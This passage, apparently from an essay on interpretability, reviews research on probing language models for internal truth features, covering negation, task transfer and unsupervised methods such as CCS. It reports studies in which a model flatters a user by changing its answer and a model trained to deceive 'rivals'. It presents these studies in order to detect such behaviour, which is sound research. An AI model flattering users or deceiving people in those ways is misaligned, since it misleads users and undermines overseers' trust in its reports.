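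Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, would add the condition that a belief is defective if it is false. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states of this kind. If a simple but false picture of the world predicts the text best, the model's picture is not defective for being false. Tracks in the snow likewise carry information about animals without being beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make some of the model's states defective when false, and those states could then become beliefs.

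This condition seems less important for answering questions, because a reading can be useful whether or not it counts as a belief. But the argument implies that if a feature developed because it helped to predict text, we should trust it least where people often write something false.

### Truth features in 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly uses probes trained on labelled sentences, so it no longer relies on logic alone to identify truth. The main dispute is whether models represent truth in the same way across different sentences and tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is optimistic that they do. It questions the conclusion that probes fail on negated sentences and suggests that the result depends more on the language model than on the probe. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) examines a slightly different feature, whether the model's own answers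 are correct. In three models, a probe trained on one task often failed on others, and probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely separate parts of the model's activity.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) help explain why researchers disagree about negation. They trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." They scored each probe from 0 to 1, where 1 means it ranks every true sentence above every false one, 0.5 means it is guessing, and 0 means it gets the order backwards. At layers 4 to 10, the probes scored nearly 1 on sentences like those they were trained on but about 0 on negated ones. A probe that detected whether the city belongs with the country, rather than whether the sentence is true, would score this way. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on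 both kinds of sentence, so researchers could reach different conclusions depending on which layer they examined.

Probes did worse on harder sentences, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. A probe trained on such sentences scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just showing it the statement, also changed the direction that the probes found. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and note that larger models or ones that reason at length may differ.

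In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides of the dispute are partly right. They tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction, such as who carried the ring to Mordor. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes almost completely failed to detect flattery. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. When the model changed its answer to please the user, the probes scored about 0.55 at distinguishing the changed answer from an honest one.

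A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on every one, including flattery. So a model may have a general truth feature even when a probe trained on one subject fails to transfer, because that probe may not have found it. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some features that track truth everywhere, some that track it in a single area and some in between. Under Lewis's rule for several realizations, "true" would name nothing in such a model, but Field's rule would let us accept an answer on which all the good candidates agree.

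However, the general feature did badly on the standard of use. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along a direction specific to one subject, the model became more confident of correct answers. Pushing along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The general feature is the one we would most like to read, but it may only indicate truth without being what the model uses to answer.

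### When truth and obedience coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) contains an especially clear case of a false candidate. In the study, a model answered questions truthfully for allies and deceived rivals. With allies, the true answer was always the answer the model was supposed to give. A probe trained only on those cases could not distinguish the true answer from the expected one, because their labels were identical.

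When the researchers tested that probe on rivals, it scored 0.006, almost perfectly backwards, because it had learned to detect the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the model did represent the truth, and the first probe missed it because of the examples used to train it. In those examples the true and prescribed answers matched, as the two reporters' answers did for the vault. Adding cases in which they differed solved the problem, but the researchers could do this only because they knew the right answers.

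We also need to know whether a model that says something false believes it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to distinguish a model that merely plays a character from one that has taken on the character's beliefs. It cites Slocum and colleagues, who found in 2025 that further training can implant false facts that behave much like real knowledge, though implanted facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world were less stable. If a model believes a falsehood, even a perfect probe for its beliefs will label the falsehood as true, and we would have to check the claim against the world to find the error.

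### Searching without labels today

We lack labels for the questions we most need help with, so researchers still work on searches like CCS. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and newer methods on Llama 3.1 models. They also trained probes on easy labelled questions and applied them to hard ones, but no method they tested did reliably well.

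One difficulty was the same as in 2023. When used to identify which public statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. A second difficulty was that CCS works best when about half the examples are true, but in a search for malicious code, 99 percent or even all of the programs may be harmless. Combining several searches, or combining a search with easy labelled questions, helped only somewhat.

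The third difficulty concerns sentences that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Canavan and colleagues combined solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low and the political claims in between. None of the methods did this reliably. Part of the problem for CCS is its definition, whose second platitude requires either a sentence or its opposite to be true. That holds for "cats are mammals", but not for "the clay's mass increased" in Newton's sense of "mass".

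Even a middling score would be ambiguous, like the probabilities of one half in de Blanc's corridor, so the AI would have to explain what the score meant. If the feature gives a confident score on a factual question unlike any it has been tested on, the AI should report the score and add that nobody has checked whether the feature tracks truth on that subject.
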